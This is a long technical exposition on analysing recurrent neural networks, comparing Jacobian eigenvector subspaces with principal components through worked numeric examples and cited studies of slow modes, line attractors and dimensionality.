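The length of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and doubling rₐ halves lₐ. If rₐ has length one, lₐ·d is the distance that the mode contributes along rₐ. Numerical routines often return only the right eigenvectors, as the columns of a matrix, and the left eigenvectors are then the rows of its inverse. The formula in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this inverse, but the text describes the top left eigenvector as the top row of the matrix itself. *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust Encoding of Familiar Stimuli* (Wang, Niu and Lee, 2024) uses "mode" for the left eigenvector alone.

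### Time constants

In discrete time, the time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is a number of steps. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues used steps of 50 milliseconds, so their average largest eigenvalue of 0.98 in one class of model corresponds to 2.5 seconds, more than three times the 750 milliseconds they analyzed. Time constants this long are very sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the 100 fitted models, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean, 0.96 to 1.00, corresponds to time constants from 1.2 seconds to infinity.

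In continuous time, a mode evolves as e^(λt), and its time constant is −1/λ, or −1/Re(λ) if λ is complex. If one update covers a short interval Δ, the two kinds of eigenvalue are related by

λ(discrete) ≈ 1 + Δ·λ(continuous)

A perfect memory therefore has an eigenvalue of one in discrete time and zero in continuous time. If a discrete eigenvalue is zero, the network forgets the disturbance in a single step. Papers use both conventions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* reports eigenvalues near zero as the sign of a memory, whereas *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports an eigenvalue near one.

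A mode retains most of a disturbance until the end of the task only if its time constant is much longer than the task. If the two are equal, 37% of the disturbance remains at the end, and keeping 90% requires a time constant about 9.5 times the length of the task. In a network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on restaurant and business reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so by the end of it, 84% of the first word's effect on the slowest mode remains, compared with 17% for the next two.

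A slow point adds a constant drift f to each step. After k steps, the drift has moved the state along mode a by (lₐ·f)(1 − λₐᵏ)/(1 − λₐ), which is about k·(lₐ·f) if λₐ is close to one. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. We can check how much this matters in a particular case by calculating the accumulated drift. At q = 10⁻⁸ on Sussillo and Barak's scale, the state moves about 0.00014 per step, or at most 0.025 over 175 steps along a slow mode whose left eigenvector has length one. This drift is harmless if the stored values differ by much more than 0.025 and the state stays close enough to the slow point for the Jacobian to remain accurate.

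### Two ways to project onto a slow direction

Suppose the linearized update of a network with two units has the Jacobian

J = [[0.99, 0.49], [0, 0.5]]

The eigenvalues of J are 0.99 and 0.5, with time constants of 99.5 and 1.44 steps. The slow mode has the right eigenvector r₁ = (1, 0), so its activity lies entirely in the first unit. Its left eigenvector is l₁ = (1, 1), since (1, 1)J = (0.99, 0.99). The fast mode has r₂ = (−1, 1) and l₂ = (0, 1).

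Now disturb only the second unit, by d = (0, 1). This disturbance is perpendicular to r₁, so it seems to have nothing to do with the slow direction. But l₁·d = 1 and l₂·d = 1, so d is the sum of one unit of r₁ and one unit of r₂, whose first coordinates cancel at the start. After k steps, the state is

(0.99ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ, 0.5ᵏ)

The first coordinate rises from 0 to 0.49 after one step and 0.73 after two. It peaks at 0.93 after six steps, then declines slowly to 0.37 after a hundred. The network stores almost all of the disturbance in a direction perpendicular to the one it arrived in.

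The perpendicular projection onto r₁ takes the dot product with r₁ itself and gives 0 for this disturbance. The eigenvector projection takes the dot product with l₁ and gives 1, which is the amount that enters the slow mode. The two projections can also disagree in the other direction:

| Disturbance | Perpendicular projection | Eigenvector projection | First coordinate after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
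| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.903 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.904 |

For several modes, the chosen right eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix R_m, and the matching left eigenvectors form the rows of L_m. The eigenvector projection is R_m L_m, and the perpendicular projection is R_m(R_mᵀR_m)⁻¹R_mᵀ. Both map every state into the same slow subspace, but the eigenvector projection removes activity along the other right eigenvectors, while the perpendicular projection removes activity at right angles to the subspace.

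Only the eigenvector projection gives coordinates that can be predicted without knowing the rest of the state. In the example, the sum h₁ + h₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.99 at each step, whatever the state. The first coordinate follows h₁(t+1) = 0.99·h₁(t) + 0.49·h₂(t), so predicting it also requires h₂. For the two-unit running total with the line attractor along (1, 1), the Jacobian is symmetric, so the left and right eigenvectors point in the same direction and the two projections agree.

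The length of l₁ shows how far apart the projections can be. If r₁ has length one, the length of l₁ is one divided by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is about 1.41 in the example, where the angle is 45°. A length close to one means that it hardly matters which projection an analyst uses, and a length of ten means that the vectors are 84° apart. (Vectors this far apart also allow temporary growth, which eigenvalues do not show.)

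The choice also matters less once the fast modes have decayed, because l₁ and r₁ then give the same coordinate along the slow direction. A perpendicular projection is therefore fairly safe for states recorded late in a delay and least safe just after an input. Pagan and colleagues use this timing in their theory of how rats select relevant evidence. A pulse perpendicular to a line attractor does not immediately change the position along the line, but it can do so as the other modes decay. They could estimate the direction of the line from rat recordings but could not observe the left eigenvector directly. In a trained network, an analyst can compute both vectors from the equations.

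### How many modes to keep

The number of dimensions is easiest to choose when the eigenvalues have a clear gap. The networks in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* estimated a two-dimensional quantity from noisy observations. At every fixed point, they had two very slow modes, and all the others decayed much faster, so two dimensions are the obvious choice. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a network trained on artificial reviews had a single mode with an eigenvalue very close to one at each slow point.

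But a gap identifies only the longest memory. The second task also contained the word "extremely", which strengthened the next word, and "not", which reversed the meaning of the next four. The network handled these words with separate, quickly decaying modes. A subspace containing only the slowest mode shows the running total but not the computation that determines how much each word adds to it.

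If the eigenvalues have no gap, the length of the task can set the cutoff. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues classified a mode as slow if |λ| was above 0.8, which corresponds to a time constant of more than 224 milliseconds, or about a third of the period they analyzed. They chose this value because their models inferred strong inputs during the first third, and a slow mode would preserve much of that input until the end. By this standard, 55% of the modes were slow in one class of model, which had 18 dimensions, and 35% to 41% were slow in the other, which had 16. That makes about ten slow modes in the first class and six in the second, too many to plot. Choice-related activity lay mainly along modes with |λ| between 0.7 and 0.8 early in the trial, and along modes above 0.9 late in the trial. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore have excluded the modes that carried most of the early choice-related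 activity.

Wang and colleagues used a different reference point, the time constant of a single neuron. In their model of the visual cortex, the activity of an isolated excitatory neuron decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so any mode that lasts longer must persist because of the connections between neurons. This rule separates modes by their cause, but it left many slow modes with similar time constants and no obvious cutoff. The team kept the 20 slowest and repeated the analysis with other numbers of modes, which is a sensible precaution whenever the spectrum has no gap.

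A complex eigenvalue requires two dimensions because the real and imaginary parts of its eigenvector span the plane in which the activity rotates. Neither part is meaningful alone, because multiplying the eigenvector by a complex number changes both parts but not the plane. For example, the pair 0.9 ± 0.1i has an absolute value of 0.906, a time constant of about 10 steps and a rotation period of about 57 steps. Activity in this plane turns by about 64° in the time it takes to shrink to 37% of its initial size. If a cutoff falls between the two members of a pair, an analyst has to keep both or drop both. A real negative eigenvalue such as −0.99 needs only one dimension. It has the same time constant as 0.99, but the activity changes sign at every step, so a linear readout can't use it as a steady memory.

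At saddles, ranking modes by their time constants gives the wrong order. An eigenvalue of 1.5 means that activity grows by a factor of e in about 2.5 steps, whereas activity with an eigenvalue of 0.9 takes about 9.5 steps to shrink by the same factor. The decaying mode therefore ranks first, and the unstable one may be left out. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, the unstable direction at a saddle determined which memory the network would settle into. Sorting by |λ|, or by the real part of λ in continuous time, puts the unstable modes first, so an analyst can keep all of them and add as many slowly decaying modes as the task requires.

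The number of unstable modes can differ from one fixed point to another. In networks that assign sentences to one of seven intents, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) identifies stable fixed points, saddles with one unstable direction and saddles with two. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) also reports stable points and saddles for this task. Taking the same number of eigenvectors from every point would include an unnecessary direction at some points or omit an unstable one at others.

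### From many fixed points to one subspace

The simplest solution is to use one representative point. For each trained network and context, Pagan and colleagues linearized at the fixed point whose output was closest to zero, where the network was closest to changing its decision. They report that other fixed points gave mostly similar dynamics. If so, one point is enough, and there is no need to average eigenvectors across points.

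Averaging the top right eigenvector over all the points uses more information, but the  
signs have to be matched first. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and numerical routines may return either one. Averaging ten nearly identical vectors, five of them with reversed signs, gives a vector close to zero. The usual fix is to compare each vector with a reference, such as the readout weights, and reverse it if the dot product is negative. On a strongly curved line, the dot product with a fixed reference may pass through zero, so it is safer to compare each vector with its neighbour along the line.

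If several modes have similar eigenvalues, their order may change from one point to the next, and averaging the "top" eigenvector across points then mixes different modes. This can happen on Sussillo and Barak's sheet of slow points, where each point has two eigenvalues near zero. The two eigenvectors span a well-defined plane even when their order is ambiguous, so an analyst should combine the planes instead of the individual eigenvectors.

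A singular value decomposition (SVD) can combine the chosen right eigenvectors from all the fixed points into one subspace. The eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix V. The first left singular vector of V is the unit vector with the largest sum of squared dot products with those columns. The second maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. Squaring removes the sign, so the eigenvectors' signs don't have to match. The squared singular values measure how much of the stacked vectors each dimension captures.

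A few details affect the result:

- A PCA routine is not a substitute, because it subtracts the mean first. If all the eigenvectors have the same direction and sign, subtracting their mean leaves nothing.
- Two slow eigenvectors at the same fixed point may be almost parallel, in which case their shared direction counts nearly twice. Replacing them with two perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane corrects this. The real and imaginary parts of a complex eigenvector need the same treatment.
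- The search may find 200 points in one area and five in another, which gives the first area 40 times the weight. An analyst can select evenly spaced points or weight them.

Averaging the eigenvectors and taking their SVD give different results when the eigenvectors turn from one fixed point to the next. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) examines networks in which the slow states form a ring. It fits a closed curve through these states and computes the Jacobian's eigenvalues at reference points along the curve. On a perfect circle, the slow eigenvector is tangent to the circle, so it turns through all directions in the plane. If the eigenvectors are evenly spaced and all point the same way around the circle, their average is zero. Their SVD gives two equal singular values, correctly showing that the slow motion spans a plane.

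Averaging eigenvalues avoids the problem of signs but doesn't produce a subspace. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* averages the largest |λ| over each network's slowest points. This average can be used to compare memory across networks, but two networks with the same average could hold their memories in different directions.

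None of these methods produces a shared left eigenvector. The averaged left and right eigenvectors may not have a dot product of one, so using them together can overstate or understate what the network stores. To measure how much of an input enters memory, it is better to use the left eigenvector of the nearest fixed point and pool only the resulting numbers.

### Three axes for context-dependent integration

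A subspace of slow directions shows where the network holds information but may not show the inputs arriving. One solution is to combine a slow eigenvector with input directions. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo did this for a network that receives two noisy streams, labelled motion and colour. A constant context signal indicates which stream the network should add up. They followed a construction that Mante, Sussillo, Shenoy and Newsome had introduced for this task in 2013:

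1. For each context, compute the top right eigenvector at every point of linearization and average these vectors. The result is the choice axis, along which the running total moves.
2. Take the weights from the motion input to the hidden units as the second axis, and the weights from the colour input as the third.
3. Make the three vectors mutually perpendicular and project the states and fixed points onto them.

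None of these axes depends on how much the activity varies. Smith and colleagues used the same construction for ordinary networks and for networks trained together with their linearization.

The third step changes what the axes mean. Suppose the choice axis is (1, 0) and the motion weights are (0.6, 0.8). If the choice axis comes first, the perpendicular motion axis is (0, 1), and a motion input of size one appears as 0.6 along choice and 0.8 along motion. If the motion axis comes first, the same input appears as pure motion. Both orders give the same subspace but different coordinates within it. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues put the decision axis first when they built a similar plot from brain recordings. They also show the angles between the axes before the adjustment, so readers can judge how much the adjustment changed the axes.

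The input weights B also only approximate the direction in which an input moves the state. In a tanh network, that direction is a column of J_inp = GB, which accounts for how responsive each unit is at the fixed point. B gives the exact direction only if the analyst describes the state by each unit's summed input before the tanh. Both descriptions give the same eigenvalues and the same load on the slow mode, but their right eigenvectors differ by the factor G. Pagan and colleagues point out that in the coordinates before the tanh, a change of context cannot appear as a change in the input direction, because that direction is always B. An analyst using those coordinates therefore has to attribute the whole effect of context to the recurrent dynamics.

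A single choice axis works well if the slow eigenvectors are nearly parallel. If they instead lie in one plane and turn steadily through 90° from one end of the line to the other, their average points in the middle direction, and projecting onto it shortens the line by 10%. The error is largest at the ends, where each eigenvector is 45° from the average and movement along the line appears 29% smaller than it is. The two input axes don't correct this unless they happen to lie in the direction of the turn. An SVD of the same eigenvectors assigns 82% of their summed squared length to the first dimension and 18% to the second, which shows that one axis isn't enough.

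Soldado-Magraner and colleagues encountered this problem when they fitted a single linear model to the activity of a trained network. The network integrated evidence along a curved line, which one linear mode cannot represent. In the fitted models, 20% to 22% of the modes were slow, even though a straight line attractor needs only one. A model fitted to a whole trajectory can therefore have more slow modes than there are at any single fixed point.

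### Eigenvectors, lines of fixed points and their principal components

When fixed points form a line, three directions are easy to confuse. The slow right eigenvector comes from the Jacobian at one point. The tangent of the line is the direction from that point to its neighbours. The first principal component of the fixed points is the direction in which the whole set spreads out most.

For an exact line attractor, the first two coincide. Let h\*(s) be the fixed point at position s along the line, so that F(h\*(s), x) = h\*(s) for every s. Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to s gives

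J t = t

where t = dh\*/ds is the tangent. The tangent is therefore a right eigenvector with an eigenvalue of exactly one. On a line of slow points, the equation becomes Jt = t + df/ds, so the tangent is nearly an eigenvector if the drift f changes little along the line.

But a slow eigenvector does not imply a line of fixed points. The network with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5 has a slow direction, but its linearized update has only one fixed point, so its set of fixed points has no tangent direction and no principal components.

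Isolated fixed points can even spread out at right angles to the slow eigenvectors. Consider two units that don't interact:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(2·h₁(t))

h₂(t+1) = 0.9·h₂(t)

The fixed points are a saddle at (0, 0) and two attractors near (0.96, 0) and (−0.96, 0), so their first principal component is the first axis. At both attractors, disturbances decay with a time constant of about half a step along the first axis and 9.5 steps along the second. Pooling the slowest eigenvector from each attractor therefore keeps the second axis and loses the first, which distinguishes the two memories. Adding the saddle's unstable eigenvector, which lies along the first axis and has an eigenvalue of 2, restores it.

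Different constant inputs can also spread fixed points out, in directions that depend on the inputs. If an input x stays on, its contributions from all earlier steps add up, and in the linear approximation a stable fixed point moves by

Σₐ rₐ (lₐᵀ J_inp x) / (1 − λₐ)

Wang and colleagues derive the continuous-time version, in which each mode's time constant replaces 1/(1 − λ), and apply it to the fixed points that their network reaches for different images. A slow mode with λ = 0.99 magnifies a constant input by a factor of 100, and a fast mode with λ = 0.5 magnifies it by a factor of 2. In the example with these eigenvalues, a constant input of (0, 1) moves the fixed point by (98, 2), almost exactly along the slow direction. But a constant input of (1, −1) has no component along the slow direction, so it moves the fixed point by (2, −2), along the fast one. If a task provides only inputs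 along (1, −1), the principal component of the fixed points is the fast direction.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, determined the main axis along which the points spread, and measured how closely the leading right eigenvector of the Jacobian at each point matched that axis. A close match is evidence for a line attractor because the two directions come from different calculations. An analyst who defines the slow direction as the first principal component of the fixed points can no longer run this test.

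Published plots often use another set of directions, the principal components of the trajectories. Jamkhandi and colleagues computed these from the hidden states and projected the fixed points into the same space. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* plots its fixed points in the first three components of the activity, which account for about 85% of the variance. Such a plot shows where the fixed points are, but the subspace still comes from PCA. An arrow for a slow eigenvector shows only the part of the eigenvector that lies in that subspace. If the eigenvector has length one and its arrow has length 0.3, 91% of the eigenvector's squared length lies outside the subspace.

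## Why persistence and variance rank directions differently

In the two-unit running total, a large irrelevant input can turn PC1 away from the memory direction. The input size required depends on the eigenvalues. For a linear network driven by random input, one equation gives this threshold exactly and also shows when PCA and the Jacobian yield the same directions.

### The covariance of a noise-driven network

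Near a stable fixed point, add a random disturbance ξ(t) to the linearized update:

δ(t+1) = Jδ(t) + ξ(t)

The disturbances have mean zero and covariance Q, and each is independent of the earlier ones (white noise). They can represent noise inside the network or an unpredictable task input. A task input with covariance X gives Q = J_inp X J_inpᵀ, so the input Jacobian determines which directions the input disturbs most.

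Let Σ(t) be the covariance of δ(t) across many runs. Multiplying each side of the update by its own transpose and averaging over runs gives

Σ(t+1) = JΣ(t)Jᵀ + Q

The cross terms average to zero because the new disturbance is independent of the current state. If every eigenvalue of J is below one in absolute value, Σ(t) settles at a stationary covariance Σ that satisfies

Σ = JΣJᵀ + Q

This is the discrete Lyapunov equation. Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics*, writes its solution as a series for Q = I. For any Q, the series is

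Σ = Q + JQJᵀ + J²Q(Jᵀ)² + …

The first term comes from the latest disturbance, the second from the one before it, and so on. The PCs of a long recording are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The PCs therefore depend on both J and Q, while the Jacobian's eigenvectors depend only on J.

### When the two rankings agree

Suppose that J is symmetric and that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so Q = σ²I. Each term of the series is then σ² times an even power of J. Applying the series to an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ gives

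Σv = σ²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …)v = σ²/(1 − λ²) · v

Every eigenvector of J is therefore also a PC. Its variance and time constant both increase with |λ|, so keeping the top few directions by either measure gives the same subspace.

For slow modes, the factor 1/(1 − λ²) is close to half the time constant. With λ = 0.99, the factor is 50.3 and the time constant is 99.5 steps. The relation is exact in continuous time. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020) show in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses* that a symmetric network with equal white noise has the covariance −(σ²/2)J⁻¹, so a mode with time constant τ has variance σ²τ/2. They use this relation to decide which connections can be removed without changing the network's dynamics. Their proof requires symmetric connections and strongly leaking neurons, and they acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet these conditions.

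The result also holds for every normal J, with |λ|² in place of λ². If J is non-normal, its eigenvectors can't all be chosen perpendicular, as PCs always can, so the two sets differ even when the noise is equal in all directions.

Persistence and variance can also rank the same direction last. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2025) describes a linear network with one strong connectivity component, −10·uuᵀ, added to weaker random weights. The Jacobian has an eigenvalue near −11 along u, so activity there decays about 11 times faster than in an unconnected neuron. When the network received smooth random input of similar strength in every direction, the PC with the least variance lay within 8° of u, and the variance along u was less than 1/132 of the variance along a random direction. Both PCA and a ranking by time constant would therefore discard u,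 even though it dominates the weights.

A direction that both methods discard may still matter for the task. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) derives a negative feedback loop along the output weights of a linear network that learns to suppress noise in its output. The feedback lowers both the variance and the time constant in the one direction that the output depends on. The fact that both methods discard a direction is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

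### A slow mode with little variance

Now keep J symmetric but let the noise differ between directions. Take two perpendicular modes with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5 and independent noise. If the noise variance in a mode is q, the activity variance is q/(1 − λ²), which gives:

| Noise variance in slow mode | Noise variance in fast mode | Activity variance in slow mode | Activity variance in fast mode | Slow mode's share |
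|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.3 | 1.33 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.050 | 1.33 | 3.6% |

The slow mode multiplies its noise variance by 50.3 and the fast mode by 1.33, so the fast mode has the larger variance once it receives more than about 38 times as much noise variance as the slow mode. This requires its typical disturbance to be only about six times as large.

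A task can easily produce this ratio. Suppose one word in 40 carries evidence and moves a running total up or down by one unit, while every word moves the fast mode up or down by one unit. The variance ratio is then 40, just enough to make the fast mode PC1.

Keeping only PC1 leaves a model that follows z(t+1) = 0.5·z(t) plus noise. A disturbance persists for 1.4 steps in this model, compared with 99.5 in the full network. In the second row of the table, the model retains 73% of the variance, enough to pass the 70% cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima describe. In the third row it retains 96% but still lacks the full network's long memory.

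Engineers who simplify large simulations have the same problem. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) write in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* that models that keep only high-variance coordinates often forecast poorly when the system is sensitive to low-variance ones, as in many fluid flows. Their alternative, related to balanced truncation in control theory, accounts for both the variance along a direction and that direction's effect on later outputs.

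Unequal noise can also make the rankings agree more closely. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained linear networks to keep a decaying total of white noise. With small initial weights, training created one slow mode and aligned the input weights with it. Nearly all the noise then entered that mode, which made it PC1 as well. With large initial weights, the recurrent weights barely changed and the network approximated the required memory by mixing many existing modes, so there was no single slow direction for either method to find.

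If one source of noise disturbs both modes, the PCs may not match either eigenvector. Suppose a single random input with variance one moves the state by 0.1 along the slow mode and by 1 along the fast one. The noise variances are again 0.01 and 1, but the disturbances are now correlated. For a symmetric J, the covariance between modes a and b is Q_ab/(1 − λₐλ_b), which here is 0.1/0.505 ≈ 0.20. This tilts PC1 by about 13° from the fast mode towards the slow one.

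A mode's variance also depends on how its input is correlated over time, and many task inputs are correlated from one step to the next. If each mode receives an input of the same variance and successive values have a correlation of 0.9, the slow mode has 248 times the variance of the fast one, compared with 38 times for white noise. An input that changes sign at every step makes a mode alternate with amplitude 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.50 for the slow mode and 0.67 for the fast one. The fast mode is then PC1 even though both modes receive the same input.

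### Trials of finite length

A perfect integrator has λ = 1, so 1/(1 − λ²) is infinite and the integrator has no stationary variance. If every trial starts from the same state, the variance along the integrating direction is qt after t steps, so its share of the total variance depends on how long the trial lasts.

If the eigenvalue 0.99 in the worked case is changed to 1, that mode becomes an integrator. With the noise variances still at 0.01 and 1, the integrator's variance averaged over all the steps of many T-step trials is 0.01·(T + 1)/2, while the fast mode's stays near 1.33. The integrator accounts for about 28% of the variance in trials of 100 steps and 65% in trials of 500. It becomes PC1 when trials reach about 265 steps, although the Jacobian is the same for every trial length.

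PCA of a single run can also make noise look like structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a random walk with many more dimensions than steps. Even when the steps are equally variable in every direction, PC1 accounts for about 60% of the variance and the first 12 PCs for about 95%. Along each PC, the walk follows a cosine curve, so plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a smooth arc. They were studying how a network's weights change during training, but their derivation applies to any such walk. A smooth arc in a plot of hidden states could therefore come from accumulated noise rather than a curved line attractor.

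*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a paper on influenza evolution, describes a check that computes the PCs from the first half of a walk and measures the variance along them in the second half. If the walk has no preferred direction, PC1 loses most of its dominance in the second half. If a network has one integrating direction and all its other modes decay, the variance should stay concentrated along that direction.

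### Dependence on units

The choice of units affects the two methods differently. Let P be an invertible matrix, and describe the state by h′ = Ph instead of h. Multiplying one unit's activity by ten is a change of this kind. The Jacobian and the covariance become

J′ = PJP⁻¹ and Σ′ = PΣPᵀ

If Jv = λv, then J′(Pv) = PJv = λ(Pv). The eigenvalue stays the same, and Pv describes the same displacement of the network in the new units. But if a is a PC, meaning an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, then Pa is generally not an eigenvector of the new covariance matrix PΣPᵀ, unless P only rotates or reflects the space, or scales all of it equally.

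Suppose each mode in the worked case belongs to a single hidden unit, with an activity variance of 0.50 for the slow unit and 1.33 for the fast one. Multiplying the slow unit's recorded activity by 1.63 equalizes the variances, and any larger factor makes the slow mode PC1. A factor of ten raises the slow mode's share of the variance from 27% to 97% but leaves the eigenvalues at 0.99 and 0.5.

A common remedy is to divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which is equivalent to running PCA on the correlation matrix. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods for assigning atomic charges, points out that this makes the result independent of each variable's scale. But it gives a nearly silent unit as much weight as a very active one. In the worked case, both units then have a variance of one and no correlation, so PCA can't rank them. *Connectivity structure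 and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024) predicts how this normalization affects the number of high-variance dimensions in larger random networks.

Angles depend on the units as well. In the two-unit running total, the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first unit's activity by ten gives the Jacobian

J′ = [[0.75, 2.5], [0.025, 0.75]]

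Its eigenvalues are still 1 and 0.5, but its eigenvectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), about 11° apart. The change of units alone has made a symmetric matrix strongly non-normal. The slow subspace still contains the same network states, but its angle to any other subspace may have changed.

*Theory IIIb* (2018) explains that a nonlinear change of coordinates also preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point if the change and its inverse are both smooth. A change that is only continuous preserves the number of stable and unstable directions, but not how fast activity decays or grows along them.

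This matters when researchers ask whether two networks perform the same computation. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) criticize Dynamical Similarity Analysis, a popular method that fits a linear description to each system and then looks for a rotation or reflection that matches them. But two descriptions of the same dynamics may be related by a matrix P that is neither, as in the rescaled running total. In tests on a one-variable system, their own method recognized copies with relabelled states, while Dynamical Similarity Analysis didn't. However, their method had the advantage of being given a family of candidate relabellings that included the correct one.

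*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that in networks trained on a three-bit memory task, the geometry of the activity varied with the architecture and activation function, while the arrangement of fixed points was more similar across networks.

### Activations and firing rates

Researchers can describe the same unit by its activation u, which is its summed input, or by its firing rate r = φ(u), where φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) credits Miller and Fumarola with showing in 2012 that the two standard continuous-time equations are equivalent through u = Wr + b. The Jacobian for the firing rates, which *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) also uses, is (−I + GW)/τ, where G holds the slopes of φ and τ is the time constant of a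 single neuron. For the activations, it is (−I + WG)/τ. If none of the slopes is zero,

GW = G(WG)G⁻¹

so the two Jacobians are similar matrices, meaning that a change of coordinates turns one into the other. That is why the two descriptions share their eigenvalues and their eigenvectors differ only by the factor G. A silent ReLU has a slope of zero, in which case G⁻¹ doesn't exist, but GW and WG still have the same eigenvalues.

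The PCs of activations and firing rates can differ much more. Suppose the activations of two tanh units fluctuate slightly with equal variance, one around 0 and the other around 2. The slope of tanh is 1 at 0 and 0.07 at 2, so the second unit's firing rate has about 1/200 the variance of the first unit's. If the slow mode lies mainly in the second unit, PCA of the firing rates could miss it even if PCA of the activations would find it.

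The number of dimensions also depends on the description. A common measure is the participation ratio,

(Σₐ σₐ²)² / Σₐ σₐ⁴

where σₐ² is the variance along PC a. It equals D if D components share the variance equally. In random tanh networks, *Dimension of activity in random neural networks* (2022) finds a larger participation ratio for firing rates than for activations. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) also finds different values for a unit's input and output, except in a linear network.

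*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) compares both participation ratios with the dimension of the attractor, which depends on how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge. These rates are the same in any smooth coordinates, so a network with invertible units has one attractor dimension but two participation ratios. A low participation ratio doesn't rule out another slow mode. In the third row of the worked case, the ratio is 1.08, but the second dimension contains the only long memory.

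### Measuring overlap between subspaces

Principal angles measure how closely the two subspaces agree. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors, with the m columns of U spanning the top PCs and the k columns of V spanning the slow subspace. Slow eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular, so they must be orthogonalized first. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction. If they have the same dimension, an angle of 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other.

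Containment summarizes the overlap in a single number:

containment = (sum of squared singular values of UᵀV) / k

Containment is the average share of a slow basis vector's squared length that lies within the PC subspace. A random unit vector in N dimensions has an average squared component of 1/N along any axis, so the chance level for m PCs is m/N. With ten PCs from a network of 100 units, a containment of 10% is no better than chance.

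Containment alone can hide a slow direction that the PCs miss. Two planes with principal angles of 0° and 90° have a containment of 50%, and so do two planes with both angles at 45°. In the first case the PCs miss one slow direction entirely, and in the second they capture half the squared length of each. Containment also gives a mode that lasts 1,000 steps the same weight as one that lasts 20. All the angles are worth reporting, as is the share of the slowest eigenvector that lies inside the PC subspace.

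The chance level assumes that every direction is equally likely. Activity in a trained network is usually concentrated in a few directions, so subspaces estimated from the same activity overlap more than random ones, whatever their function. A stricter baseline uses random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activity. Individual PCs are ambiguous when their variances are nearly equal, because small changes in the data can rotate them within the subspace they span. Comparing whole subspaces avoids most of this problem, as long as the last PC kept and the first one dropped don't have nearly equal variances.

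### Restricting the network and removing directions

Overlap measures only geometry, so testing whether a subspace supports the computation requires running the network. In a restricted simulation, a researcher projects the state onto the subspace after every update, usually with the mean or a fixed point subtracted first. If the network still performs the task, the retained directions are sufficient for the tested trials. In the worked case, the network keeps its long memory when restricted to the slow mode but loses it when restricted to PC1.

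Failure is harder to interpret, because the projection may push the state into a region that the network never visits, where a small error can have large effects. Krause, Cook and colleagues encountered this in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), in a related test that restricted the weights instead of the state. They trained networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and sine-wave generation. Fewer than ten PCs explained over 95% of the activity variance. But when the researchers rebuilt the weight matrix from its own highest-variance components, two example networks needed 88 and 86 components to match the original performance.

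Adding components also didn't improve performance steadily. In one integration network, going from 60 components to 61 sent trials with opposite correct answers to the same endpoint. The extra component slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, and the network could not correct this later. A researcher who tested only one of the two sizes would have misjudged how many dimensions the task needs.

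Krause and colleagues then ranked directions by how much removing each one from the weight matrix changed the network's next state, measured at states along its usual trajectories. On average, 15 of these "operative dimensions" were enough for integration and 29 for the sine waves. Even with this ranking, the first few dimensions often worsened performance, because they mattered mostly late in the trial and could not sustain the activity needed earlier.

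The choice of trials also matters. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) attributes interpretable low-dimensional computation and robust generalization to different components of the connectivity in networks trained by reinforcement learning to integrate information and select actions. A restricted network might therefore pass on familiar trials but fail on trials that require precision or differ from its training.

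The reverse test removes a subspace and keeps everything else. If the network still performs well, the removed directions weren't necessary on those trials. A collapse in performance shows that the subspace was necessary in some way, but not that it contained the memory.

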